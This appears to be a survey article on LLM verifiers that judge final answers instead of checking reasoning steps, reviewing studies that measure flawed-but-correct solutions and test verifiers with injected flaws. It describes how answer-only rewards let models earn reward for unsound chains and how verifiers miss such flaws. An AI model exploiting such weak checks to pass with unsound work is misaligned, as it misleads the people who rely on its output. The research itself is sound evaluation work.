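# Verifiers that judge answers instead of checking reasoning steps

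## What a verifier does and three ways it can reach a verdict

In research on large language models, a verifier is a model that judges a solution written by a person or another model. A solution consists of a written sequence of reasoning steps, called a chain, and a final answer. The verifier reads the problem and the solution and gives a verdict, in the simplest case "correct" or "incorrect". It can base this verdict on the final answer instead of checking, as one would expect, whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A derivation that makes no sense will then pass as long as it ends with the right number. Most of the research on this shortcut concerns mathematics, where problems tend to have a single answer that anyone can check, so its findings may not hold for fields such as law or medicine.

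*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. A problem x has a true answer y\*(x). A response r contains a reasoning chain and a final answer a(r). A verifier V takes the pair (x, r) and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. A response counts as correct when a(r) = y\*(x), regardless of the chain, so a verifier that accepts a nonsensical chain with the right answer is scored as correct. This scoring is reasonable for studying how well verifiers pick out right answers, but a high score is weak evidence that the verifier read the steps.

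### Uses and kinds of verifier

Verifiers are often used to select among many solutions that a model writes to the same problem. The verifier scores the solutions, and the system either keeps the best one (best-of-N sampling) or discards those the verifier rejects (rejection sampling). Zhou and colleagues draw 64 responses per problem, keep those that the verifier marks correct, and measure what share of them have the right final answer. Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer doesn't matter here to someone who only wants the answer.

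A verifier's mistakes do more harm in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a loop in which a model writes a solution, a verifier scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring solutions more likely. If the verifier accepts bad reasoning, the model learns to produce more of it.

Verifiers are also used for grading. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had both language models and people grade worked solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct with no flaw in the reasoning. Some evaluation metrics also rely on a grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution as a success only if both its final answer and its chain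 of reasoning are correct. A language model judges the chain. If that model looked only at the answer, the metric would just count right answers, like the metric it is meant to improve on.

Verifiers also differ in how they are built. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution and is trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, and its labels come from human annotators or, more cheaply, from the final answers a model reaches when it continues from that step. A generative verifier is a general language model prompted to write a critique and a verdict.

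A verifier that uses a PRM has to combine the step scores into a verdict. Xiao and Zhu give two options, the minimum and the average. The minimum fits the idea that one invalid step makes the whole derivation invalid. Suppose the steps of a four-step chain score 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. The minimum is 0.05, so the solution fails. The average is about 0.73, which could well clear a threshold.

None of this shows how a given verifier reaches its verdict. The prompt in *OPV* (2025), for example, tells the verifier to check every small logical inference, but the model may not do so.

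### Grading with an answer key

Verification differs from grading against an answer key, where the grader already has the right answer and only has to decide whether the solution's final answer matches it. The grader doesn't examine the reasoning, though matching can be fiddly because 0.25 and 1/4 have to count as the same answer. Zhou and colleagues used an answer key to establish which of their responses were correct. They graded with a program called Math-Verify and used a language model as an additional grader to catch correct answers that the program had marked wrong.

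Much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models works the same way. In the setup of Wen and colleagues, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the chain. The program that checks the answer isn't taking a shortcut when it ignores the chain, because its only job is to match the answer. Papers in this area often call this program a "verifier", but a verifier in the sense used above has no answer key, and its instructions usually ask about the reasoning. For instance, the verifier prompt in *Trust but Verify* (2026) contains the sentence "You are evaluating reasoning quality, not checking against a known answer."

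### Right answers and sound chains

Wen and colleagues give the chain and the answer separate marks. One indicator is 1 when the chain is logically accurate and complete, the other is 1 when the final answer is correct, and this makes four combinations:

- A sound chain with a right answer.
- A flawed chain with a wrong answer.
- A flawed chain with a right answer. This is a flawed-but-correct solution: at least one step is invalid, missing or unsupported, and the final answer is right anyway.
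- A sound chain with a wrong answer, as when a solver works everything out properly and miscopies the result into the last line.

A verdict of "correct" on a solution whose reasoning is flawed is a false acceptance, even if the final answer is right.

A right answer is some evidence of a sound chain. How much depends on three quantities that Wen and colleagues define: p, the probability that a chain is sound; α, the probability that a sound chain ends in the right answer; and β, the probability that a flawed chain does. Bayes' rule then gives

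P(sound chain | right answer) = pα / (pα + (1 − p)β).

If, for illustration, α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and half of all chains are sound, then three quarters of the correct answers come from sound chains. If only one chain in ten is sound, as might happen on problems that are hard for the solver, that share falls to one quarter. The answer being verified is equally correct in both cases.

Wen and colleagues prove, however, that a common training algorithm that rewards only right answers will, on average, push a model toward sound chains if it samples enough solutions per problem. They assume that a sound chain is more likely than a flawed one to end in the right answer (α > β), which is plausible in mathematics. But any single flawed chain that ends in the right answer still earns the full reward.

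### One fraction, five solutions

A small problem is enough to show how a verifier's strategy affects its verdicts. The task is to simplify 16/64, and the right answer is 1/4. Here are five solutions:

- **(a)** 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Answer: 1/4.
- **(b)** Strike out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. Answer: 1/4.
- **(c)** 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Answer: 1/5.
- **(d)** 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 5. Answer: 1/5.
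- **(e)** Strike out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. The verifier does not get to see the answer.

Mathematicians call the trick in (b) anomalous cancellation. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition under which it works. If the numerator has the digits a and b and the denominator has the digits b and c, striking out b leaves the value unchanged when (10a + b)c = a(10b + c). For 16/64, both sides equal 64. Of the 720 fractions of this form with nonzero digits that are not all the same, only four satisfy the equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. On 12/24, the trick gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. The trick is therefore nearly worthless as a method, but anyone who looks only at solutions with right answers will see only the cases where it works.

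People, too, can be slow to object to it. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells Haim Shapira's story of simplifying 16/64 this way in front of an engineering class and waiting more than a minute and a half for a student to comment.

Xiao and Zhu give an example a little more like what a model might write. To solve 2x + 4 = 10, the chain starts with the claim that x must be half of 10, which is 5. It then subtracts 2 for no stated reason and concludes that x = 3, which is the right answer.

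### Step checking and the two shortcuts

Step checking means deciding whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) formally defines a verifier that outputs YES for a step if it is a valid inference from these, assuming the preceding steps are correct. This assumption lets the verifier attribute an error to the step that introduces it. In (d), the faulty step is 64 ÷ 16 = 5. The answer 1/5 follows validly from that step, so a step checker rejects the solution only because of the division.

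Every step before the last line of solution (c) is true, so a checker that stopped there would accept it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by calling a reasoning trace valid only when its steps are locally correct and consistent with one another and with the final conclusion. Under that definition, the last line must also be checked, and it fails because 1/5 does not follow from 1 and 4.

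What counts as a flaw is partly a convention. *OPV* prompts its verifier to excuse an early mistake that the solver later corrects. Sun and colleagues instruct their graders to take marks off a solution that has all its steps but in scrambled order. Two verifiers could therefore disagree about the same solution even if both read every line.

Answer matching means reaching a verdict from the final answer instead of the steps. One form is independent solving, in which the verifier works out its own answer and compares. For 16/64 it gets 1/4, so it accepts (a) and (b) and rejects (c) and (d), without checking what (b) does with the sixes. Sun and colleagues use the term a bit more broadly, for a verifier that solves the problem first and then compares the answer, the steps or both. The problem arises only if the verifier compares just the answers. This shortcut also depends on the verifier's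 competence. A verifier that miscalculated and got 1/5 would reject the sound solution (a) and accept (c) and (d).

The other form doesn't require the verifier to solve the problem. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) calls it chain-answer agreement. The verifier accepts a solution because its final answer matches its chain, whether or not either is right. The two match in (b), where the striking-out leaves a 1 over a 4 and the answer is 1/4, and in (d), where the chain arrives at 1 and 5 and the answer is 1/5. Only (c) has an answer that doesn't match its chain.

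These are the verdicts that each strategy predicts, if the verifier carries it out without slips:

| Solution | Step checking | Independent solving | Chain-answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Divide by 16, answer 1/4 | accept | accept | accept |
| (b) Strike out the 6s, answer 1/4 | reject | accept | accept |
| (c) Divide by 16, last line changed to 1/5 | reject | reject | reject |
| (d) Claim 64 ÷ 16 = 5, answer 1/5 | reject | reject | accept |
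| (e) Strike out the 6s, answer hidden | reject | no answer to compare | no answer to compare |

### Reading a strategy off the verdicts

Researchers can't directly see which strategy a verifier follows, so they infer it from how the verifier judges solutions with known flaws. Often they plant the flaw themselves, a technique called error injection. The table shows the logic behind most of these experiments. Only row (b) separates step checking from both shortcuts. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test of this kind, "Right for Wrong Reason", in which a model must write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation and an evaluator must notice the error. The main dataset of Sun and colleagues also consists of such cases. They point out that a model that only solves the problem and compares answers will miss the invalid reasoning.

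Row (b) cannot distinguish the two shortcuts, since a verifier using either one would accept it. Taşaltı and colleagues distinguish them by comparing the equivalents of (c) and (d). They take a solution with a correct answer and make two damaged copies. In the first, they change only the final answer. In the second, they replace the correct value with the same wrong number wherever it occurs, so that the chain supports the wrong answer. A step checker should, if anything, be more likely to reject the second copy, because it contains more bad mathematics. A verifier that solves the problem independently should reject both equally often. A verifier that accepts the second copy more often than the first must therefore be responding to the agreement between chain and answer.

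An experiment needs row (a) because it tests the verifier on a sound solution. A verifier that rejected everything would get (b) right, and without (a) it would look like a careful step checker.

Real verifiers may use more than one strategy. Sun and colleagues note that a verifier that first solves the problem may still examine the intermediate steps, and its own solution can help by showing where the other chain departs from it. The same verifier may also check one solution carefully and the next carelessly, so the experiments report acceptance rates over many solutions. These rates can be ambiguous. A verifier that checks the steps properly in 60 percent of cases and only compares answers in the rest would accept 40 percent of solutions like (b). So would a verifier that never looks at the answer and overlooks the flaw 40 percent of the time.

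Hiding the answer, as in (e), is one way to tell these two apart. The inattentive step checker should still accept about 40 percent of the chains, while the mixed verifier no longer has an answer to compare with its own. The experimenter has to remove the 1/4 from every line where it occurs. Even then the method can fail, since a verifier could strike out the sixes itself, get 1/4, and compare that with its own result.

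## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so how much this matters depends on how common such solutions are. Several groups have measured this by having people, or sometimes a strong model, read solutions with right answers and look for flaws. They found flaws in anywhere from almost none to about half of the solutions. The rate varies with the difficulty of the problems, the models that solved them and what the readers counted as a flaw.

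### Harder problems, more flawed solutions

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts annotate 3,400 solutions to problems from four public datasets. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and the sample contained equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. The annotators, all with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, marked the earliest step that contained an error or declared every step correct. Errors included wrong calculations, unwarranted assumptions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications that affect the solution's validity. These are the results for the solutions with right answers:

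| Dataset | Level | Right answers | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | high school competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The pattern held for all the solvers, and none stood out. It also fits Bayes' rule, under which flawed chains produce a larger share of the right answers when fewer chains are sound.

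The figures depend on which solutions were kept after annotation. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of up to five, agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30 percent. For a flawed solution, the annotators also had to agree on which step was wrong. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80 percent of the solutions eventually labeled correct, but on only 48 percent of those eventually labeled as containing an error. Flawed solutions were therefore probably discarded more often than sound ones, so the true rates of flawed reasoning may be somewhat higher.

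Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same trend with a smaller set of problems. They used 100 problems from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH and the 90 problems of the 2022 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The solvers were three general Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Human annotators went through the solutions with right answers and looked for four types of error:

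- **Jump in reasoning:** the solution omits essential steps and leaps to the answer.
- **Logical error:** it misapplies a theorem, contradicts itself, or relies on an assumption that the problem doesn't grant.
- **Calculation error:** it gets some arithmetic or algebra wrong, perhaps with a second mistake that cancels the first.
- **Conceptual error:** it misreads a theorem, a concept or the problem itself.

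Most of the errors were logical. The annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake.

Model size alone did little to prevent flawed reasoning behind correct answers. On AIME, a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of flawed-but-correct solutions than a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Flawed solutions also tended to be long, and on MATH they were about 60 percent longer than all solutions with correct answers. But length can't fully explain how often they occur, because flawed solutions were shorter on Omni-MATH than on AIME, and their rate on Omni-MATH was much higher.

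### Drawing more samples

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling and three other methods still produced right answers with flawed reasoning. One of the three, weighted self-consistency, adds up a reward model's scores for each final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The other two, diverse verifier tree search and Monte Carlo tree search, build a solution step by step, guided by a process reward model (PRM). For each method, the researchers compared the share of problems with a right answer to the share with a right answer and no flaw in the reasoning. Both shares generally rose with N, the number of samples, but the gap between them remained.

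The gap matters more for Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N solutions has the right answer. On AIME, Pass@N was far higher than best-of-N when only the answers counted, but the difference was considerably smaller once the annotators had removed the flawed solutions. So for a good part of the problems a model seems able to solve with enough attempts, it reaches the right answer only through bad reasoning. Even a perfect verifier choosing among all the samples would find sound solutions to fewer problems than Pass@N suggests.

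*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct answers based on flawed reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards for right answers only. When a solution needed both a right answer and sound reasoning to count, the model's Pass@N score on AIME 2024 levelled off at around 64 samples. At 1,024 samples it was 26.7 percent, 31.2 points below the score for right answers alone.

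Training on answers alone might produce more solutions with flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters on 90 AIME problems. The model trained with answer-only rewards used flawed reasoning in 7 of its 27 correct answers (25.9 percent), compared with 4 of 25 (16.0 percent) for the standard instruction-tuned version. These samples are too small to settle the question.

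### Reasoning models

Most of these solvers write a fairly short solution straight away. Reasoning models think at length before writing up an answer, and the results for them look contradictory. Wang, Yang and colleagues examined a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Of its 69 correct answers on AIME, only 2 had an error in the write-up, and in both cases the preceding thinking was correct.

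Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found flawed reasoning in half of the solutions with correct answers. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 problems, of which 146 ask for an answer and the rest for a proof. The problems come from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad and OpenMathReasoning, a public collection of problems from an online forum. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged them with access to the official solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different annotators. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

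The models got 117 of the 146 answers right. The annotators found sound reasoning behind 58 of these, or 49.6 percent. On the IMO problems, none of the 13 right answers had a sound derivation. Across the whole dataset, logical fallacies accounted for 59.8 percent of the flawed solutions and guessing for 34.1 percent. Guessing included cases where the model spotted a pattern in a few examples but never proved it.

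This study's introduction gives 57.7 percent as the share of flawed solutions in the OpenMathReasoning sample, but in the results table that figure is the share of right answers with sound reasoning. The flawed share would then be 42.3 percent.

Part of the difference between 2 in 69 and 59 in 117 arises because IMO questions are much harder than AIME questions. The rest may well come from how the two studies treated logical gaps. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that many of the write-ups left out critical details, which made the reasoning hard to check, but their count of two appears to include only outright errors. Guo and colleagues failed a solution for a logical gap, and the AIME figure could have been a good deal higher under that rule.

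### What counts as a flaw

One set of annotation rules can be stricter than another about some flaws and more lenient about others. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers problems in physics and mathematics, annotators mark any false statement as an error, even if the solver later corrects it or it has no bearing on the result. They don't count a missing derivation as an error if the statement it should have supported is plausible and not demonstrably false. Under these rules, a solution with a corrected mistake fails, while one that states a true formula without deriving it passes. Both verdicts are reversed under the rules of Wang, Yang and colleagues.

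Many flawed-but-correct solutions are close to such boundaries. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws in the output of their 4-billion-parameter model into six types. In the largest group, with 34 cases, the model used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 in a problem where x turns out to be 2. Some graders would accept that, but few would accept the 22 numerical coincidences, illustrated again by the cancelled 6s in 16/64, or the 21 "Miracle Steps", where muddled reasoning suddenly produces the correct expression.

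The newest rates use a different definition. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) count "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer by search, enumeration or guessing instead of the derivation the problem calls for. They report rates of 2.2 percent on common mathematics problems, 28.3 percent on olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Across recent models, between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of right answers were hacks. The figure was 21.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 11.0 percent for Kimi-K3.

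An automatic judge produced these rates. To test it, Ren and colleagues had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts called 35.2 percent of them hacks, but the sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, so this isn't a natural rate. The automatic judge found 61 percent of the experts' hacks, and the reported rates are described as lower bounds for this reason. But it follows from the same figures that about a third of the judge's flags were on solutions the experts had passed. The judge's total (32.4 percent) is close to the experts' (35.2 percent) partly because its missed hacks and mistaken flags offset each other.

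A hack doesn't have to contain a flawed step, either. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it replaces the number-theoretic derivation they expected. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer. A step checker would be right to accept this solution, so the hack rates can't be used directly as rates of flawed reasoning.

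### Almost no mismatches on MATH-500

One study, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these findings. It tested several models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and found that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning against a reference solution.

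Mismatches were far more common in a second task, in which a model reads two responses to a prompt, writes a critique of them and picks the better one. The share of correct picks that came with a flawed critique was 26.10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model built for such comparisons. A critique counted as flawed if it overlapped too little with one written by a person, so a critique that made true but trivial points could also fail.

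Their explanation is the number of possible answers. A model that compares two responses will pick the right one half the time by guessing, whereas a mathematics problem has countless wrong answers. The formula of Wen and colleagues shows the size of this effect. Suppose half of all reasoning chains are sound and a sound chain gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Flawed chains then produce about 36 percent of the right answers if they are right half the time, but only about 2 percent if they are right 2 percent of the time.

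This explains the difference between the two tasks well, but not why Zheng and colleagues found errors in 18.8 percent of right-answer solutions to MATH problems, which have the same kind of answers and come from the same source. It also assumes that a model with a flawed derivation can reach the right answer only by luck. Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the dataset, these included the right answer for 33 to 73 percent of the problems. The figure was 83 percent for problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, against 63 percent for other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers in training. Even if flawed chains reach the right answer only 2 percent of the time, they account for about 17 percent of right answers when problems are so hard that only one chain in ten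 is sound.

Difficulty explains much of why correct answers seem to rest on flawed reasoning far less often on MATH-500 than on olympiad problems. Explaining the discrepancy on MATH itself requires looking at the solvers and the readers.

The twelve models in *ProcessBench* date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models make fewer errors on the same questions. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which their small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. On these, 12 of o4-mini's 25 right answers rested on flawed reasoning, compared with 4 of 29 for GPT-5. Because the questions were selected this way, neither rate is a usable estimate for ordinary problems, but the two models can still be compared. The rates from 2024 and 2025 therefore describe the models of that time. Today's models would probably do better on MATH, but their users would probably give them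 harder problems.

Doctoral-level annotators checked each step for Zheng and colleagues, while a language model checked the MATH-500 solutions. That model had a reference solution and may have passed some bad derivations because they ended in the same place. There is also some reason to doubt its judgment. When Wang, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each of 49 critiques was correct, it agreed with the human label only 73 percent of the time. That was a different task, without a reference to compare against, so the result only suggests caution about the near-zero figure. Wang, Yang and colleagues had models look for flaws in solutions that people had already labelled, and even GPT-4o did poorly. But GPT-4o is older than Gemini 2.5 Pro and had no reference solution, so it remains unclear how much of the discrepancy comes from the difference in who or what checked the steps.

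### Why ordinary accuracy hides the problem

Even where correct answers with flawed reasoning are fairly rare, a verifier that ignores the reasoning can miss a large share of all flawed solutions and still score well. Let *a* be the share of solutions with right answers and *f* the share of those with flawed reasoning. Assume also that a wrong answer always means flawed reasoning, which is close to true in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found an error in more than 99 percent of solutions with wrong answers, and in MathOlympiadEval every wrong answer came with flawed reasoning.

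Now take a perfect answer matcher, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Its only mistakes are the flawed solutions with right answers, a share *af* of the total, so

accuracy = 1 − af.

The flawed solutions consist of those with wrong answers, 1 − a, and those with right answers, af. The matcher catches only the former, so

share of flawed solutions caught = (1 − a) / (1 − a + af).

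The first two rows below use made-up values, and the third uses the counts from MathOlympiadEval:

| Right answers (a) | Flawed among them (f) | Accuracy | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 33% |

Between the first row and the second, the solver improves but the verifier stays the same. The verifier's accuracy hardly changes, but the share of flawed solutions it catches drops from 93 to 51 percent, because it can catch only those with wrong answers, and most of those are gone. For the verifier to keep catching 93 percent at a = 0.95, *f* would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent. A test set built from a strong solver's ordinary output can therefore make an answer matcher look like a competent step checker. In the third row, accuracy does reveal the matcher's weakness, but only because half of the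 right answers rest on flawed reasoning. *ProcessBench* guards against this by requiring the location of the first error, which a comparison of final answers can't supply.

A real verifier that solves the problem itself will sometimes get it wrong. This adds two quantities. Let *r* be the probability that the verifier rejects a right answer because its own is wrong, and *w* the probability that it accepts a wrong answer because it made the same mistake as the solver. If *r* is the same for sound and flawed chains, then

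accuracy = a(1 − f)(1 − r) + afr + (1 − a)(1 − w),

share of flawed solutions caught = [afr + (1 − a)(1 − w)] / (1 − a + af).

The two kinds of mistake have different effects. With a = 0.95 and f = 0.05 as before, setting r = 0.1 and w = 0 lowers accuracy from 95 to 87 percent but raises the share of flawed solutions caught from 51 to 56 percent. The verifier is no better at detecting bad reasoning, but it catches more flawed solutions because it now rejects a tenth of all right answers, and some of these happen to rest on bad reasoning.

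With r = 0 and w = 0.3, accuracy falls only to 94 percent, but the verifier catches just 36 percent of the flawed solutions. This could happen when the solver and verifier are the same model, or closely related models, and tend to fail in the same way on the same problems. The verifier then also accepts flawed solutions with wrong answers, which barely lowers overall accuracy.

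## Test sets of flawed solutions with correct answers

A verifier that only checks final answers can go unnoticed when tested on a strong solver's ordinary output. Researchers therefore collect solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, either by introducing flaws into sound solutions or by looking for naturally occurring cases in model output.

Sun and colleagues built their Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset of 1,001 worked mathematics problems by corrupting sound solutions. About half of the problems come directly from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest come from *ProcessBench*. They added *ProcessBench* because models are less likely to have seen a newer dataset in training. But it pairs new solutions with old GSM8K and MATH problems, so adding it does little to stop a model from remembering the answers. A verifier that remembers the answer to a problem can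 compare it with a solution's final answer without solving the problem.

### Four ways to damage a solution

Each item has one of four flaws, and the final answer stays as it was:

- Missing premises (258 items). The solution is intact, but the problem has lost a fact that it needs. In the example from the grading instructions, the problem asks only how many students are catching up on homework. The solution starts from a class of 24, half of them reading and a third playing board games, none of which the problem mentions.
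- Shuffled reasoning (259 items). The steps appear in random order. Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the solution opens by adding 22 hours and 11 hours. It works out the 22 two lines later and the 11 further down.
- Missing reasoning (228 items). An essential step is gone. Henry rides 60 miles, stops after 20, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40 and concludes that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without ever using the 15.
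- Circular reasoning (256 items). Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote solutions that assert the answer in academic language. Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that there must be 20 trucks.

Sun and colleagues checked the items by hand, but some are less clear-cut. For example, the solution about Jeff also shows that 20 and its double, the number of cars, add up to the full set of 60. This checks the answer but does not derive it, and GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks.

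Items with missing premises differ from the rest because a verifier can't solve them itself unless it remembers the original problem or takes the missing number from the solution. If it accepts the solution anyway, chain-answer agreement is a better explanation than plain independent solving, since the answer does follow from the written steps.

### Scores and controls

The verifiers graded each solution from 0 to 3 using a rubric and six graded examples. A 2 allows for minor errors, a 1 covers significant errors such as logical leaps, and a 0 means that nothing in the solution is correct or that it invents premises. Sun and colleagues counted any grade below 3 as a detected flaw. This is generous, because the verifier didn't have to identify the right flaw or treat it as serious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 19.9 percent of the VAIR solutions a 2, and all of these counted as detected flaws.

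Nine reasoning models also attempted the 861 original problems and graded two control sets, one of the original sound solutions and one of solutions with wrong reasoning and wrong answers. Every model solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5 percent of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4 percent of the solutions with wrong answers.

Their results on VAIR were much worse:

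| Model | VAIR solutions graded below 3 |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

The other four models, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models do better, but even the best gave full marks to a sixth of the flawed solutions. All the models did worse on MATH problems than on the easier GSM8K problems.

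Suppose a verifier judges solutions only by comparing final answers. It solves every solvable problem correctly and rejects any solution to an unsolvable one. It would catch only the 258 items with missing premises, for a score of 26 percent. That is almost exactly o1's score, although o1 may have reached it with a different mix of verdicts. The other models must be doing more than matching answers, at least some of the time.

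Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the control solutions, which have wrong answers, whereas most VAIR solutions keep the wording of the originals. A verifier might therefore mark down the controls more often because of Gemini's style rather than their wrong answers. Sun and colleagues tested this with 240 new wrong solutions that imitate the tone, notation and layout of the originals. GPT-5 marked down 97.5 percent of them, compared with 51.6 percent of the VAIR solutions, so style can't explain the gap.

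Style may still have helped a little. Claude Opus 4.7 gave full marks to 2.6 percent of the original wrong solutions but to 11.25 percent of the imitations. GPT-5.4 gave full marks to 6.25 percent of the imitations. Sun and colleagues describe the rerun as near ceiling, which is fair for Gemini 3.1 Pro (99.6 percent detected) but a bit optimistic for Opus.

A bigger difference between the two sets is the kind of flaw they contain. The wrong solutions contain outright mistakes, such as 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000, while the VAIR solutions omit steps, scramble them or assert them without justification. The controls show that models catch false arithmetic that leads to a wrong answer, but not that they would flag a missing step if the answer were wrong. Testing that requires keeping the flawed chain and changing only the answer.

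### How people did

To test whether only models have this weakness, Sun and colleagues gave the same rubric and examples to 195 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from VAIR and three from each set of controls. Participants could use a calculator but not an AI system. They earned $10, plus ten cents for every item they got right.

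Participants solved 80.8 percent of the problems and detected the flaw in 74.5 percent of the VAIR solutions, a gap of 6.3 points. For GPT-5 the gap was at least 43 points. On the controls, participants gave full marks to 83.1 percent of the sound solutions and marked down 80.3 percent of the solutions with wrong answers.

The participants must have read the steps to reach 74.5 percent, because someone who solves 80.8 percent of the problems and rejects only answers that differ from their own would reject only about a fifth of the solutions with right answers. They also took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem. The models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems, which suggests that their failures aren't due to lack of effort.

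However, the comparison favors the participants in two ways. Their problems all came from GSM8K, while more than half of the VAIR items are based on the harder MATH problems. They also marked down 16.9 percent of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5 percent for any model. A simple way to correct for this strictness is to subtract the share of sound solutions marked down from the share of flaws detected. This leaves about 58 points for the participants, 42 to 48 for GPT-5, and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5, so the participants still beat GPT-5 but not the best models.

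The graders were members of the public with at least a secondary education, and each graded three VAIR solutions. A mathematics teacher might do far better, or might have quite different standards for full marks.

### Are missing and reordered steps errors?

Those views matter because a reader could reasonably object that half of VAIR's items contain no false statement. Henry's solution leaves out a subtraction, but everything in it is true and most people can supply the missing step. Jake's solution has every step it needs, but out of order, and a patient reader can rearrange them. The frontier models had most of their trouble with these items. They caught most of the circular solutions, but many struggled when steps were shuffled, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

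Sun and colleagues give exact rates by type of flaw for three open-weight models:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |

Without the two disputed types, Qwen3-235B's average rises from 65 to 87 percent. The disputed items make up 487 of the 1,001, or 49 percent, and GPT-5 accepted 48.4 percent of the whole set. It's therefore arithmetically possible, though unlikely, that GPT-5 accepted only disputed items. This isn't possible for o1, which gave full marks to about 749 solutions. Even if it accepted every disputed item, it also accepted about 262 solutions that were circular or lacked a premise, roughly half of all such items.

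The objection is weaker for shuffled steps than for missing ones. One of the six graded examples has its steps in the wrong order, with a note that this earns a 1. A model that gives such a solution a 3 fails to follow an instruction, whether or not the instruction is a good one. GPT-5.4 gave Jake's solution a 3 after calling the order "not ideal". Shuffled steps also fail step checking as it is usually defined, since the first line relies on numbers not yet derived.

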